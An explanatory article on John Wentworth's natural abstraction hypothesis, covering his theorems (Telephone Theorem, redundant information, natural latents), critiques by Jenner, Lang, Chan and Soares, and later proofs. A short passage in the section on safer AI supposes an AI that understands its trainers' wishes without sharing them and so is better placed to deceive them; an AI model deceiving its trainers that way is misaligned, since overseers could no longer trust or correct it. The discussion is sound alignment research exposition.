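# The natural abstraction hypothesis: John Wentworth's claim that different minds converge on the same concepts

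## What Wentworth proposed in 2020–21 and why it would matter for AI

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that the physical world allows only a limited set of good summaries, and that people, AI systems and other minds will therefore learn roughly the same ones. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to build AI systems that pursue what people want), developed it in 2020 and 2021 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites. An abstraction here is a summary of a system that drops most of the detail and keeps what matters for some range of predictions. It is natural if a wide variety of minds would learn it because of how the world works. Someone can believe that minds converge in this way and still doubt that Wentworth's mathematics describes the convergence or that convergence would make AI safer.

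### A box of gas

Suppose a sealed box holds a mole of gas, about 6 × 10²³ molecules. A full description needs six numbers per molecule, three for its position and three for its velocity. Collisions magnify errors, so even the slightest error would soon make that description useless. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an interview on an AI safety research podcast, Wentworth gave the rule of thumb that each collision between billiard balls roughly doubles the uncertainty about a ball's direction. If errors in position grow at the same rate, an error of one nanometre becomes ten centimetres after about 27 collisions.

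In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (April 2021), Wentworth pointed out that the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box never change, while chaos destroys all other information about the balls. The ideal gas law uses the same kinds of quantities. It gives the pressure as nRT/V, where n is the amount of gas, T is the temperature (a measure of average energy), V is the volume and R is a constant. Predicting the pressure therefore takes only three numbers, rather than the more than 10²⁴ needed to describe every molecule.

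*Maybe Insensitive Functions Are a Natural Ontology Generator* argues that where colliding hard balls are a good model of a gas, even a superintelligence would track the conserved quantities and treat the rest as random, just as a physicist does. Two very different minds that want to predict the gas would therefore end up with the same few variables because of how the gas behaves. But Wentworth told AXRP that chaos puts physics on "easy mode", and nothing as tidy as the conservation of energy picks out a tree or a chair.

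### Information at a distance

Wentworth needed a definition that did not mention conservation, so that it would also cover trees and chairs. In *Public Static* (June 2020) he started from the idea that an abstract model leaves out information but still gives correct answers to some set of questions. A street map of New York omits the potholes but still shows the shortest route from Times Square to Central Park. He saw that this definition was too loose, because any summary qualifies if the questions are chosen to be exactly the ones it can answer.

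His remedy was to fix the questions in advance by requiring a good summary to support predictions about anything far away. He had proposed the idea earlier, in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* (2020). An astronomer predicting the sun's path treats other stars as points, because at that distance only each star's total mass and the position of its centre matter. Someone who types "4+3" into a computer can ignore the voltages in the processor, because only the numbers they encode affect anything more than a few microns away.

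Let X be the details of some chunk of the world, Y any variable far from that chunk, and f(X) a summary of X. The condition is that P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)) for every such Y. Once you have the summary, the remaining details don't change any prediction about distant things. Those details may well have effects far away, but the noise from everything in between masks them.

Four ideas from probability theory make this easier to handle, and the later mathematics relies on all of them.

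- Entropy, H(X), is the average uncertainty about a variable, in bits. A fair coin has one bit of it; a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has about 0.08.
- Mutual information, I(X;Y), is the number of bits you learn about one variable from the other: H(X) minus H(X|Y), the uncertainty about X that remains once you know Y. News that a die came up even cuts six possibilities to three, which is one bit.
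- Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once you know the third, either one is no further help in predicting the other. Two imperfect thermometers in a room tend to agree, but if you already know the true temperature, the first reading is no guide to the error in the second.
- A latent variable, or latent, is one that a mind does not observe but posits in order to explain its observables, the variables it does see. The true temperature of that room is a latent behind the two readings.

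Wentworth's condition is then that X and everything far from it are independent given f(X). For a whole system, he applied it to many chunks at once, so that the details of any chunks that are far apart are independent given their summaries. On a computer chip, once you know which voltages are ones and which are zeros, knowing the exact voltages in one piece of circuitry doesn't help you predict those in a distant piece.

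"Far away" can mean distant in space, later in time, or many steps off in a chain of causes. Wentworth left the choice to the application, but different choices can give different answers. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, imagined a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Wentworth replied that each signal is an abstraction local to the cone of air that carries it, much as the speed of a gear is local to its gearbox. By then he also had a result, the Telephone Theorem, about which information can persist over long distances.

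### The three claims

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* Wentworth divided the hypothesis into three parts:

1. Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself holds all the information that is relevant far away.
2. Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and speech.
3. Convergence: minds of many different designs learn and use roughly these same summaries.

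He regarded the first two as matters for experiment and the third as partly a matter for proof.

Wentworth's main evidence for abstractability is that science works. Billions of things could conceivably affect a sled's speed, including the phase of the moon, but controlling a dozen or so is enough to get the same speed every time. John Maxwell, commenting on the post, answered that the social sciences are an exception, and that human values are more like their subject matter than like a sled. Wentworth's wording on human-compatibility varies. He wrote in the 2021 post that the summaries are "exactly" the concepts people typically use, but in the slides for his talk *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* he made the claim for most human concepts. The weaker version is easier to believe, but it allows the concepts that matter most to be among the exceptions.

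Convergence matters most for what follows. In *Alignment By Default* (August 2020), Wentworth argued for it using the example of trees. A simulation of every molecule in a forest would predict the forest without any simple part of the simulation representing "tree". Yet researchers had found that several kinds of neural network trained for prediction contain a single neuron, or a simple combination of a few, that responds to trees. Wentworth attributed this to limited capacity. The simulation passes around enormous amounts of detail, but a real network cannot, so it has to work with summaries of the information that matters at a distance. One reader replied that these networks recognise trees in pictures, so a system trained on sounds or atomic positions might not form the same concept. Another thought the patterns depended on both the world and the learner's built-in biases, such as an expectation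 that things are coherent in space and time.

Good performance also doesn't force a system to be orderly inside. Wentworth granted on AXRP that a system could behave optimally while encrypting all its inputs and decrypting the results before output. He guessed that robustness, rather than performance alone, favours natural abstractions, because evolution and the gradual adjustment used to train neural networks tend to reach solutions that keep working when the data or the parameters shift a little. He also said that his mathematics did not yet deal explicitly with agents. In 2022, convergence was still a conjecture supported by some suggestive examples.

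### Which concepts a mind picks up

The hypothesis allows for minds that lack some concepts. People on a tropical island who have never encountered snow will have no concept of it, and an alien with no interest in the Earth's surface would have no concept of trees. In the discussion under the 2021 post, Wentworth claimed that the available concepts are approximately discrete. A mind may have or lack the concept of a tree, but there is no other natural concept that differs from it only slightly. Experience and values affect which concepts a mind takes up, but not which ones are available.

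Wentworth found support in the way children learn words. There are 2^1,000,000 possible images a million bits long, and 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort them into apples and non-apples. A learner with no prior idea of what a concept looks like would need something like 2^1,000,000 labelled examples, but babies need only one or two. This would make sense if a word had only a few, well-separated concepts it could refer to. However, the same reasoning would support any strong prior about concepts, including one that evolution put into human brains and that an AI might lack.

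Discrete concepts can still have fuzzy edges. A whale sits near the border of the fish cluster and also belongs with the mammals, which Wentworth accepted because natural categories can overlap. When a commenter suggested that concepts should vary smoothly with small changes in a mind's values, training or senses, he gave the example of points scattered in six clumps. Different algorithms will draw the borders slightly differently, and some will find two or three big clumps instead of six, but they will not produce a continuum of answers. This holds if the world is clumpy. Another reader pointed out that some data has no unique decomposition, since a uniform L-shape can be cut into two rectangles in two different ways. He predicted that two networks trained on different data would often disagree about whether a sparkly plastic Christmas tree counts as a tree.

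Maxwell's main objection was that useful concepts need not be unique. Rival schools within one science describe the same phenomenon in different terms, and some ancient cultures did without the number zero. People today may likewise lack a concept that a more capable AI will discover. He also doubted that a summary is ever clearly complete. Even after applying the gas law, you can predict a little better by checking for air currents in the box. Wentworth's remarks about snow bear on the zero example. He argued that islanders taken somewhere snowy would at once recognise snow as a thing, and he expected that people could grasp unfamiliar AI concepts in the same way, at least until the hardware is so large that a concept no longer fits in a human brain.

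Kaj Sotala brought up Polynesian navigation. Traditional navigators sailing between two islands imagine a third and track its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought the third island was an emergency refuge, though sometimes it did not exist, and the navigators had great trouble reading a map drawn from above. Sotala concluded that concepts depend on the task and the tools. Wentworth replied with his point about discreteness, that people's needs and values determine which concepts they use from a fixed set. This reply preserves the hypothesis but makes it less useful for AI. If groups of people with nearly identical brains can use such different concepts, an AI can too, and the hoped-for benefits depend on the AI having the particular concepts that people have.

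### The abstraction thermometer

Wentworth wanted to settle these matters by measurement. He planned to repeat a cycle of computing the abstractions in a detailed simulation, training various learning systems on it, checking which abstractions each had learned, and looking for theorems to explain the results. The first step required new algorithms, since brute force would mean integrating over all the noisy variables in the simulation. The eventual goal was what he called an abstraction thermometer, which would provably find all the learnable abstractions in any environment of a fairly general kind and display them in a standard form. The final test would be to point it at the real world and see whether it returned things that people recognise.

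The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker, paid for the project, and Wentworth planned to spend at least six months on it. One reviewer complained that *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* left it unclear what would count as success or failure. The complaint is fair, because whether the thermometer detects "things that people recognise" depends largely on the judgement of the person reading it.

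A volunteer tried a small part of the plan. Wentworth had suggested simulating some realistic objects, computing how each final position and momentum depends on each starting one, and extracting the few independent patterns that account for most of the dependence. Each pattern should roughly correspond to one object. The volunteer simulated hundreds of particles and found that the computed dependences grew extremely large even when the objects looked stable, perhaps because of chaos at the small scale.

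### From shared concepts to safer AI

People care about trees, cars and other people, and hardly ever about the state of a quantum field. Trees, cars and people are latents in human models of the world, so any account of what people want has to refer to these latents, and nobody knows how to define them in terms of physics. If an AI has roughly the same latents, researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, can hope to find them and then state the AI's goals in terms of them. That would help with value learning, the problem of giving a machine human aims that no one can spell out in full.

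*Alignment By Default* describes how this might happen with little deliberate effort. A system first learns to predict the world and so acquires a concept of human values. Its makers then train it on data about what people want. This data is only a proxy for human values, but the system may find it easiest to score well by using the concept it already has. For this to work, the data must be good enough to point to that concept but too noisy for the system to learn the quirks of the data-collection process instead. Wentworth acknowledged that no data may meet both conditions. He gave this second stage a 10–20% chance of working if the first succeeded, and the whole path about 10%. A more pessimistic commenter argued that a good predictor will also have a concept of what people *say* about their values, which will fit the data better.

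Wentworth's 2020 text gave the first stage, in which a broad class of systems trained for prediction ends up with a simple internal representation of human values themselves, about a 70% chance. He later said he had meant a weaker claim, that the hypothesis is true and that the *inputs* to human values, the things people care about, are natural abstractions. He had since raised his estimate for that claim to at least 85%. He was less certain that the values themselves are a natural abstraction, and named differences between cultures as the main kind of argument that they are not.

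The distinction works well for trees but less well for justice. In 2021 a reader objected that the human idea of justice probably depends on social instincts, which could have evolved differently. Wentworth again replied that natural abstractions are discrete. That would make "justice" unambiguous if it is a natural abstraction, but it is no reason to think that it is one. And because people care about justice, it is among the inputs to human values, which Wentworth was most confident were natural abstractions.

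Two years later he proposed a more direct use of shared concepts. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (August 2022) assumes that the AI has an internal concept of some suitable target, such as human values or what the user intends, and that it has developed a general-purpose search process, which can look for ways to reach any goal it is given. Researchers would locate both and rewire the search process to aim at the concept. Wentworth called this retargeting the search. It would remove the problem of inner alignment, in which a trained system pursues a goal other than the one its training was meant to instil. Researchers would still have to choose the right target, and he did not think the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

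Both assumptions drew criticism. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) grants that the AI may have concepts corresponding to what people care about, but argues that they could be very fuzzy. Others doubted that a search process could be separated so neatly from its goal. The chess program Stockfish, for example, combines search with specialised knowledge about winning, and hardly any of that knowledge would help if the goal were to keep as many pawns as possible. Wentworth replied that most of the danger comes from general systems, which will not be so specialised.

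Even if the hypothesis is true, an AI could share people's concepts without sharing their aims. It could have an excellent concept of human welfare in its model of the world and give it no place among its goals, just as a swindler can understand his victim's interests without caring about them. A reader of *Alignment By Default* also argued that a system that forms a clear concept of what its trainers want, before it has come to want the same, is better placed to deceive them. Retargeting does address motivation, but it assumes that the AI has a search process that someone can find and rewire.

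## The first theorems and their critics, 2021–23

The abstraction thermometer required a way to compute which details of a system matter far away. In April 2021 Wentworth tried an easy case, a network in which every variable is a weighted sum of a few others plus random noise. *Computing Natural Abstractions* describes a simulation of 50,000 such variables laid out on a plane, with most pairs far apart. He counted the independent patterns linking a neighbourhood of 109 variables to a distant one of 129. At most seven summary variables, and probably about three, captured everything in the first neighbourhood that helped to predict the second. When he swapped the second neighbourhood for a third, the count was similar, and two of the summary variables were almost identical to the earlier ones, with correlations of about 0.996.

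These results fit the claim of abstractability, but they came from an artificial world that Wentworth had laid out so that most things were far apart. In a network wired at random, where everything is only a few steps from everything else, the summaries grew to 10 or 12 variables and matched less reliably. The experiment also contained no learner and no human concepts, so it did not test the other two claims.

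Wentworth hoped to extend the method to realistic systems by treating them as roughly linear within small regions. In the September 2021 update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he reported that this plan had failed because of chaos. A chaotic system leaves any small region and later returns close to where it started, and its behaviour on the way determines which information disappears. An approximation that holds only inside the region misses that behaviour. He went back to theory and looked for a general version of what happens in a box of gas, where only the conserved quantities help with long-range prediction.

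### The Telephone Theorem

*The Telephone Theorem* (August 2021) takes its name from the party game in which players whisper a message down a line. Let M₀ be the original message and Mₙ the message after n whispers, each of which depends only on the one before. The mutual information I(M₀;Mₙ) can never rise as n grows, because no player can restore what an earlier player lost. It also can't fall below zero, so if it starts out finite, it must approach a limit. Near that limit, each whisper loses almost no information about M₀, so whatever information remains must pass almost perfectly from one player to the next.

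Suppose the message is a single fair bit, and each player flips it 10% of the time. The first listener has about 0.53 bits of information about the original, the second 0.32, the third 0.20 and the tenth only 0.008. If the players copy the bit perfectly, every listener has the full 1 bit. If the message contains one bit of each kind, the tenth listener has about 1.008 bits, nearly all from the bit that the players copy perfectly.

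Wentworth also showed that the surviving information is carried by a quantity that stays the same from one message to the next. This quantity is a function of each message, with fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁), and it contains everything the message reveals about the original. He called this a deterministic constraint. In the proof, fₙ(Mₙ) is the list of probabilities the nth listener should assign to the possible original messages. If the next listener has lost no information, she should assign the same probabilities, so the list is conserved.

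In the physical version, layers of the world replace the players. A toaster warms the air next to it, which warms the air beyond, and the heat can't skip a layer. Each layer is a Markov blanket, meaning that what lies inside it and what lies outside it are independent once you know its state. A distant thermometer can register the toaster's temperature only if every layer in between carries information about it. The layers can also be moments in time, such as successive snapshots of the molecules in a box of gas, where only the conserved quantities persist from one snapshot to the next.

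The copying can be inexact at every step, as long as it becomes more and more exact. In Wentworth's example, someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original, each with an independent error of about a millimetre, and throws the original away. They then cut two copies of each of those pieces, and so on. No piece exactly matches its parent, but the average length settles because the errors increasingly cancel. Cutting the tenth generation, which has 1,024 pieces, shifts the average by only about a thirtieth of a millimetre. However many generations follow, the average stays within about a millimetre of the original length.

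Wentworth was excited because the theorem seemed to make the thermometer feasible. A search for conserved quantities only has to solve equations, whereas the brute-force method has to average over all the noise between two distant places. But the theorem helps little with the search. One reader called the mathematics close to tautological, because a listener needs to keep only her probabilities for the original message and can't keep losing information for ever. The conserved quantity in the proof is just that list of probabilities, and nothing in the theorem turns it into a temperature or a length. Three other alignment researchers, Jenner, Lang and Chan, gave the first full proof in *Natural Abstractions* (March 2023). They also thought the result much narrower than Wentworth's account of it.

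### Redundant information and minimal latents

The Telephone Theorem's summary depends on how you choose the layers. In February 2022 Wentworth proposed a definition of abstraction that doesn't use layers. It treats abstractions as redundant information, meaning information you can recover from many different parts of a system. In a spinning gear, you can get a good estimate of the rotation speed from any patch of a hundred or so atoms, but you can't recover the jitter of a single atom from distant patches.

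Wentworth tests for redundancy by resampling. Suppose we record the positions and velocities of the atoms in many patches of the gear. We then erase one patch and draw a new state for it at random, with probabilities that depend on all the other patches, and keep doing this to one patch after another indefinitely. Each new patch has to turn at the same speed as the rest, so the rotation persists while the original jitter disappears. The redundant information is whatever we can still learn about the first state from the final one. Statisticians use almost the same procedure, Gibbs sampling, to draw samples from complicated distributions, but they want the starting point to stop affecting the result as soon as possible, whereas Wentworth was interested in the effect that remains.

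In the earlier theorem, information that travels far must be present in every layer it passes through. Resampling one variable disturbs at most one layer, and the other layers still determine that information. The redundant information should therefore include the long-distance summaries for every possible choice of layers.

Imperfect redundancy doesn't survive repeated redrawing. If a written record of a coin toss is always right, you can redraw the coin from the record and the record from the coin forever without losing the result. If the record is wrong one time in ten, almost nothing about the original toss remains after 100 redraws. Extra copies only slow the loss. If you have 100 measurements of a stick, each off by about a millimetre, and repeatedly redraw the length from the measurements and the measurements from the length, their average drifts by about a millimetre in 50 rounds.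 With a million measurements it drifts by a hundredth of a millimetre, but the information is still lost given enough rounds. Wentworth therefore assumed infinitely many variables and left the subtleties of the limit for a mathematician to work out.

In December 2022 Wentworth approached the problem from the perspective of the mind doing the modelling. A latent variable explains a set of observables, X₁ to Xₙ, if they are independent once you know the latent. Many latents qualify, including the useless one that lists all the observables. The minimal latent is one whose information about the observables is also contained in every other latent that qualifies. Suppose X₁ consists of a shared bit S and a private bit A, and X₂ consists of S and another private bit B. Both S alone and the pair (S, A) make the two observables independent, and S is the minimal latent.

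A short argument links minimal latents to redundancy. If you know every observable except one, the observables are trivially independent, since only one is still uncertain. So "all the observables except Xᵢ" is a latent that satisfies the independence condition, and it must contain whatever the minimal latent contains. This holds for every i, so you can erase any single observable and still recover the minimal latent's information. Wentworth regarded the agreement between his three definitions (information at a distance, redundancy and minimal latents) as some of his best mathematical evidence that he was on the right track.

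A minimal latent may not exist, though. If X₁ is a fair bit and X₂ is a copy with a 10% chance of being wrong, the two are related but have no information exactly in common, so no latent meets the conditions. Most things are more like this noisy copy than like the shared bit S. Wentworth proposed relaxing the definition for infinite systems so that any small group of variables could remain related to a finite number of others. He had no full proof that such latents always exist.

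### A theorem about summaries

Even a short summary is awkward to use if the probabilities attached to it are complicated. Wentworth hoped that a result from classical statistics, the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, would rule this out. It concerns sufficient statistics, which are summaries of the data that keep everything relevant to the quantity you want to estimate. As *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* explains, if your samples come from a normal distribution, their mean and variance are enough, however many samples you have. According to the theorem, a summary of fixed size exists only if the distribution has the form

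P(X | Θ) = (1/Z(Θ)) · exp( f(Θ) · Σ g(Xᵢ) ) · Π h(Xᵢ),

where Θ stands for the unknown parameters and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The data affect your estimate of Θ only through the sums of g(Xᵢ), and for the normal distribution these are the sums of x and x². Distributions of this form make up the exponential family, which includes most of the standard ones in statistics and the Boltzmann distribution in the physics of gases.

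The classical theorem covers only repeated, independent measurements of the same thing. Wentworth generalised it to networks in which each variable, with some exceptions, interacts with a few neighbours. He reasoned that if distant parts of the world are independent given a small summary, their distributions should belong to the exponential family, and a program could store a few functions instead of an enormous table of probabilities. He concluded on the AXRP podcast in 2022 that "we should be using exponential family distributions for abstraction".

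To apply the theorem, Wentworth needed to show that a network with only local connections stays local after conditioning on the redundant information. His proof was wrong, and by March 2023 he thought there was an 80% chance that the conclusion was false too, according to Jenner and colleagues.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who published a review of Wentworth's research the same month, found another gap. The theorem assumes that a small summary of the *data* exists, but Wentworth had argued only that there is something small to *estimate*, which does not guarantee such a summary. For example, the centre of a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, is a single number, but no summary of fixed size keeps all the information about it in a growing set of samples. Soares thought that assuming the summary was close to assuming the conclusion.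 Wentworth agreed that the gap was big and admitted that he had kept confusing the two conditions.

### What the theorems left out

Jenner, Lang and Chan thought abstraction was an important topic for alignment and were glad that someone was working on it. They separated the claim that different minds converge on the same concepts, which they called the Universality Hypothesis, from the claim that redundant information is the right mathematical description of natural abstractions. Most of their objections were to the mathematics.

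One objection was that information theory does not account for how a mind encodes what it knows. A one-way permutation scrambles data in a way that is easy to carry out and reversible in principle, but practically impossible to undo. If one mind stores X and another stores the scrambled version, their mutual information is as high as it can be, yet nobody could translate the second mind's concept into the first's. The hope of finding human concepts inside an AI depends on such translation being fairly easy. Wentworth agreed completely and replied that this problem had been his main work for the past month.

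The definitions also depend on which variables you start with. Suppose two particles on a line are either both near +1 or both near −1. You can infer from either particle's position which side the other is on, so that information is redundant. But physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and its separation. The centre is then near +1 or −1, the separation is near zero in both cases, and neither number helps you predict the other. These variables describe the same particles but don't share the redundant information.

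Wentworth answered that physics provides a strongly preferred way of dividing up the world. Things interact with their neighbours, so the variables should describe small patches of space and time, and it makes no sense to mix the states of five distant patches into one variable. How you describe the inside of each patch doesn't matter. The critics were not convinced, since it seems reasonable to describe many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it. Wentworth's reply is more persuasive for gears than for categories. He had also given the example of learning from many different pencils that pencils usually have a graphite core. In that example each variable is already a pencil, so something must have picked out the pencils before the mathematics can be applied.

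The third objection was that the theorems concern infinite limits. A gear's rotation matters to someone a few feet away, but in another galaxy it is lost in the noise. Most useful concepts involve information like this, which travels some distance but not indefinitely. A theorem about infinite distance does not cover them. A reader of *The Telephone Theorem* had already suggested asking how far each piece of information travels rather than whether it travels for ever.

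Soares pressed this point hardest, although he had independently arrived at the same aim as Wentworth. He hoped that concepts such as "window" might be a little like the energy of a box of gas, which even a superintelligence would have to rely on for long-range predictions unless it could simulate every molecule. He questioned Wentworth about the resampling theorem and learned that it needs an infinite collection of distinct variables. He also built an example in which the answer for the infinite system was not the limit of the answers for larger and larger finite ones. There are only finitely many windows in the world, so he couldn't see what the theorem had to do with them. He noted that Wentworth's result worked at infinity and broke down in finite cases, the reverse of equations physicists often use.

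Soares thought the theorem could probably be repaired. But he guessed that a definition loose enough to include windows would also include a great many other natural abstractions, and that a mind's design, training and goals would strongly influence which ones it used. If he is right, the theorem could be repaired and the convergence claim could still be false. Wentworth accepted the criticism about infinite limits and later said that the finite case had proved harder than he expected. He designed his next framework, set out in *Natural Latents*, to handle approximation.

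The most damaging objection was that the theorems do not establish the main claims of the hypothesis:

- They do not show that summaries are small. Players who copy a million-bit message perfectly satisfy the Telephone Theorem and conserve all million bits.
- They do not show that abstractions are discrete. A gear's speed and its temperature are both redundant, but so is any weighted sum of the two, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer the separate quantities.
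- They do not show that real minds learn these abstractions, because they describe the environment and leave out the learner.

Wentworth had written in 2022 that the first of his three claims, that most physical systems have small summaries at a distance, was "now basically proven", though he noted in the same passage that he had not yet dealt with the size of the summary. After the critique he conceded that he had been "a bit overexcited" and had claimed too much. He had relied on an intuition from physics that systems with deterministic constraints have only a few of them, which he now thought was arguably untrue in general.

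The critics also wanted more precision. Wentworth replied that formalising an idea before you know the right form for it is a mistake, and that academic habits reward work that is easy to defend over work that finds the truth quickly. Jenner had some sympathy with this. But the faulty proof about local connections had gone uncorrected for about a year in a text that called the main claim nearly proven, and a careful write-up might have exposed the error sooner.

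The critics also doubted that alignment research has to wait for a theory of abstraction. They pointed out that people do plenty of useful probability without measure theory, even though probability theory rests on it. They also argued that the concepts alignment researchers most want to define, such as agency and optimisation, are closer to mathematical objects than to physical ones such as trees. Wentworth had acknowledged on the AXRP podcast that his framework could not yet handle mathematical concepts such as "group". He replied to the critics that people see the need for a theory of abstraction only after repeatedly failing to define agency without one, a claim that is hard for an outsider to check.

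Finally, there were few experiments. Wentworth regarded the hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim. In April, September and December 2021 he expected to run tests soon, but two years after the project began there had been no major test. He said he had run some fairly simple checks in the summer of 2022, using the idea of information at a distance, on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. Such checks might show whether a small network carries compact summaries from one part to another, but they could hardly show whether very different minds share the concept of a tree. Jenner and colleagues thought that researchers who study the insides of neural networks were already making more progress on convergence. Wentworth said that he had plenty of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, but that for the details he was still working out, it was hard to tell whether an experiment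 measured the right thing. He had begun the theory to make those measurements possible, and by 2023 it had not yet done so.

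## Natural latents: the second formalism, 2023–26

In 2023 Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell began to rebuild the theory around error terms instead of infinite limits. *Natural Latents* sets two conditions on a latent and measures, in bits, how far a real case falls short of each. A paper of September 2025 with the same title gives the mature version. For a latent Λ and two observables X₁ and X₂, the conditions are:

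- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent once you know Λ. The error is I(X₁;X₂|Λ), the number of bits that one observable still tells you about the other.
- Redundancy: you can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone. The errors are H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂), the uncertainty about Λ that remains in each case.

A natural latent satisfies both conditions, exactly or to within a stated error. In a box of gas at equilibrium, temperature comes close to satisfying them, since any sizeable chunk of the gas gives a good estimate of the temperature and distant chunks are otherwise unrelated.

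In the earlier example, X₁ is a shared bit S with a private bit A, and X₂ is S with another private bit B. Suppose all three bits are fair coin tosses. S is an exact natural latent, but the pair (S, A) is not, because someone who sees only X₂ has a full bit of uncertainty about A. A latent that always takes the same value is trivially redundant, but it accounts for none of the dependence between X₁ and X₂, so its mediation error is 1 bit. Now let the copy of S in X₂ be wrong 1% of the time. S still mediates exactly and is still determined by X₁, but H(S|X₂) is now about 0.08 bits. A minimal latent in Wentworth's exact sense of 2022 would no longer exist, but under the second formalism S is a natural latent with a small error.

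### Alice and Bob

*Natural Latents* (2025) describes two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment. They make identical predictions about two observables, X₁ and X₂, and agree on where one ends and the other begins. Each agent's model has a latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂, but the two latents may be completely different, since models with the same predictions can have very different internal structures. The question is when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever his may be.

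Theorem 1 says that a mediator determines anything redundant. Suppose Λ mediates and Λ′ is redundant. You can work out Λ′ from X₁ and again from X₂, and the two answers always match. But once you know Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two answers are independent as well. Independent answers can match every time only if there is no uncertainty left in either, so Λ must already fix Λ′. With errors, the result is

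H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where ε_med is the mediation error of Λ and ε_red is the larger redundancy error of Λ′.

A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator, because every other mediator determines it. It is also the largest redundant latent, because it determines every other redundant latent. So any two natural latents over the same observables contain the same information.

Under Theorem 2, Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent is natural. If it is natural, it is redundant, and Bob's latent mediates, so Theorem 1 applies. For the converse, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, which mediates trivially because X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. He could equally use X₂. For the guarantee to hold in both cases, Alice's latent must be a function of X₁ alone and also a function of X₂ alone, which is what redundancy means. The theorem has to assume that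 Alice's latent mediates, since otherwise a latent with a single value would meet the guarantee.

In the paper's numerical example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is whichever of heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median is nearly redundant, because the second batch usually gives the same answer as the first. The median is in doubt only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. This has a probability of about 6%, and the uncertainty is then roughly one bit. The exact calculation gives a redundancy error of 0.058 bits, so by Theorem 1 the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. The true figure is about 0.04 bits, a third of the theorem's bound.

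Wentworth and Lorell suggest applying this to science. A physicist whose concepts are natural latents can expect them to survive in any later theory that makes the same predictions about the same two parts of the world and explains how those parts are related. Newtonian gravity survives in this way as a limiting case of general relativity.

Even when every assumption holds, the result guarantees a translation only from Bob's latent to Alice's, and Bob's may contain much more. It also guarantees only that the translation exists, so the objection about scrambled data that Jenner and colleagues raised in 2023 still applies.

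The theorems also do not show that real minds use natural latents. The paper offers informal arguments for this, much like Wentworth's earlier ones, that minds with limited capacity should favour the smallest mediator and that minds which must cope with losing any single input should favour redundant information. It also cites existing evidence of convergence, including the Platonic Representation Hypothesis about neural networks.

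### From noisy latents to exact ones

Carol's coin shows a problem with the redundancy condition. A thousand flips give a good estimate of the bias, but they don't determine its tenth decimal place. So if Λ is the precise bias, H(Λ|X₁) is large, even though the paper gives the bias of a die as an example of a natural latent.

Wentworth and Lorell started with a weaker condition. A *stochastic* natural latent must mediate, but its redundancy errors are I(Λ;X₂|X₁) and I(Λ;X₁|X₂). Once you know one batch of flips, the other should add little information about the bias. Decimal places of the bias that neither batch reveals don't add to these errors. They later introduced the stricter kind, defined at the start of this section, in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*.

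The looser condition admits too many latents. If Alice added the results of a hundred private coin tosses to a stochastic natural latent, it would still qualify, but Bob's latent could not determine those results. An early version of the paper, dated March 2025, used stochastic latents. Wentworth and Lorell called that attempt mediocre in the forum version of *Natural Latents*, mainly because every result needed an ugly caveat.

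They wanted a theorem connecting stochastic and deterministic natural latents, which is easy to prove when there are no errors. If a stochastic natural latent exists, the possible pairs of values of X₁ and X₂ fall into separate blocks, X₁ and X₂ are independent within each block, and the block's label is a deterministic natural latent. Allowing errors makes the proof hard. Rounding the bias to fewer digits makes it easier to recover from either batch, but the rounded value explains less of the connection between the batches. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof that some deterministic latent always does nearly as well as the best stochastic one.

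In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell announced their own proof, in which the errors grew by a factor of about 9. The first step discarded the latent and drew a new one at random using only one of the observables, which makes one redundancy condition exact. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had started studying natural latents to practice the proofs. After about 20 hours on this one, they found that the first step fails, and with Lorell's help they showed that it can multiply the errors without limit. For a time, Wentworth and Lorell thought the flaw was more than 80% likely to be fatal to a large part of their theory.

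The failed proof did not affect Theorems 1 and 2 of the 2025 paper, which have their own proofs. But the paper lost its justification for considering only deterministic latents. Wentworth and Lorell had believed that this restriction lost no generality, and for a year they had no proof of it.

Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen still thought the conjecture was true. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, they compared the best stochastic and deterministic latents over many distributions. For observables with two values each, the total deterministic error was never more than about 1.82 times the stochastic error, and searches with three values each gave about 1.79. They also tried to prove the conjecture using three latents that are always available: a constant, a copy of X₁ and a copy of X₂. The best of these has an error equal to the smallest of I(X₁;X₂),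 H(X₁|X₂) and H(X₂|X₁). A commenter pointed out that all three quantities can be large even when a perfect natural latent exists. In the example of the shared bit S, each is 1 bit. Harwood and Gillen guessed that an automated theorem prover might solve the problem within a year or two.

Lorell proved the conjecture in August 2026, after working for about a month with language models. The proof is in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem says that for any two observables with finitely many values, there is a deterministic latent whose three errors add up to at most 1771 times the sum of the three errors of any stochastic latent. The proof is too unwieldy for a person to learn much from, and Lorell declined to write it out in prose. Someone else, who had already formalised the conjecture by hand, connected Lorell's proof to that version, so there is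 little doubt that the computer checked the right statement.

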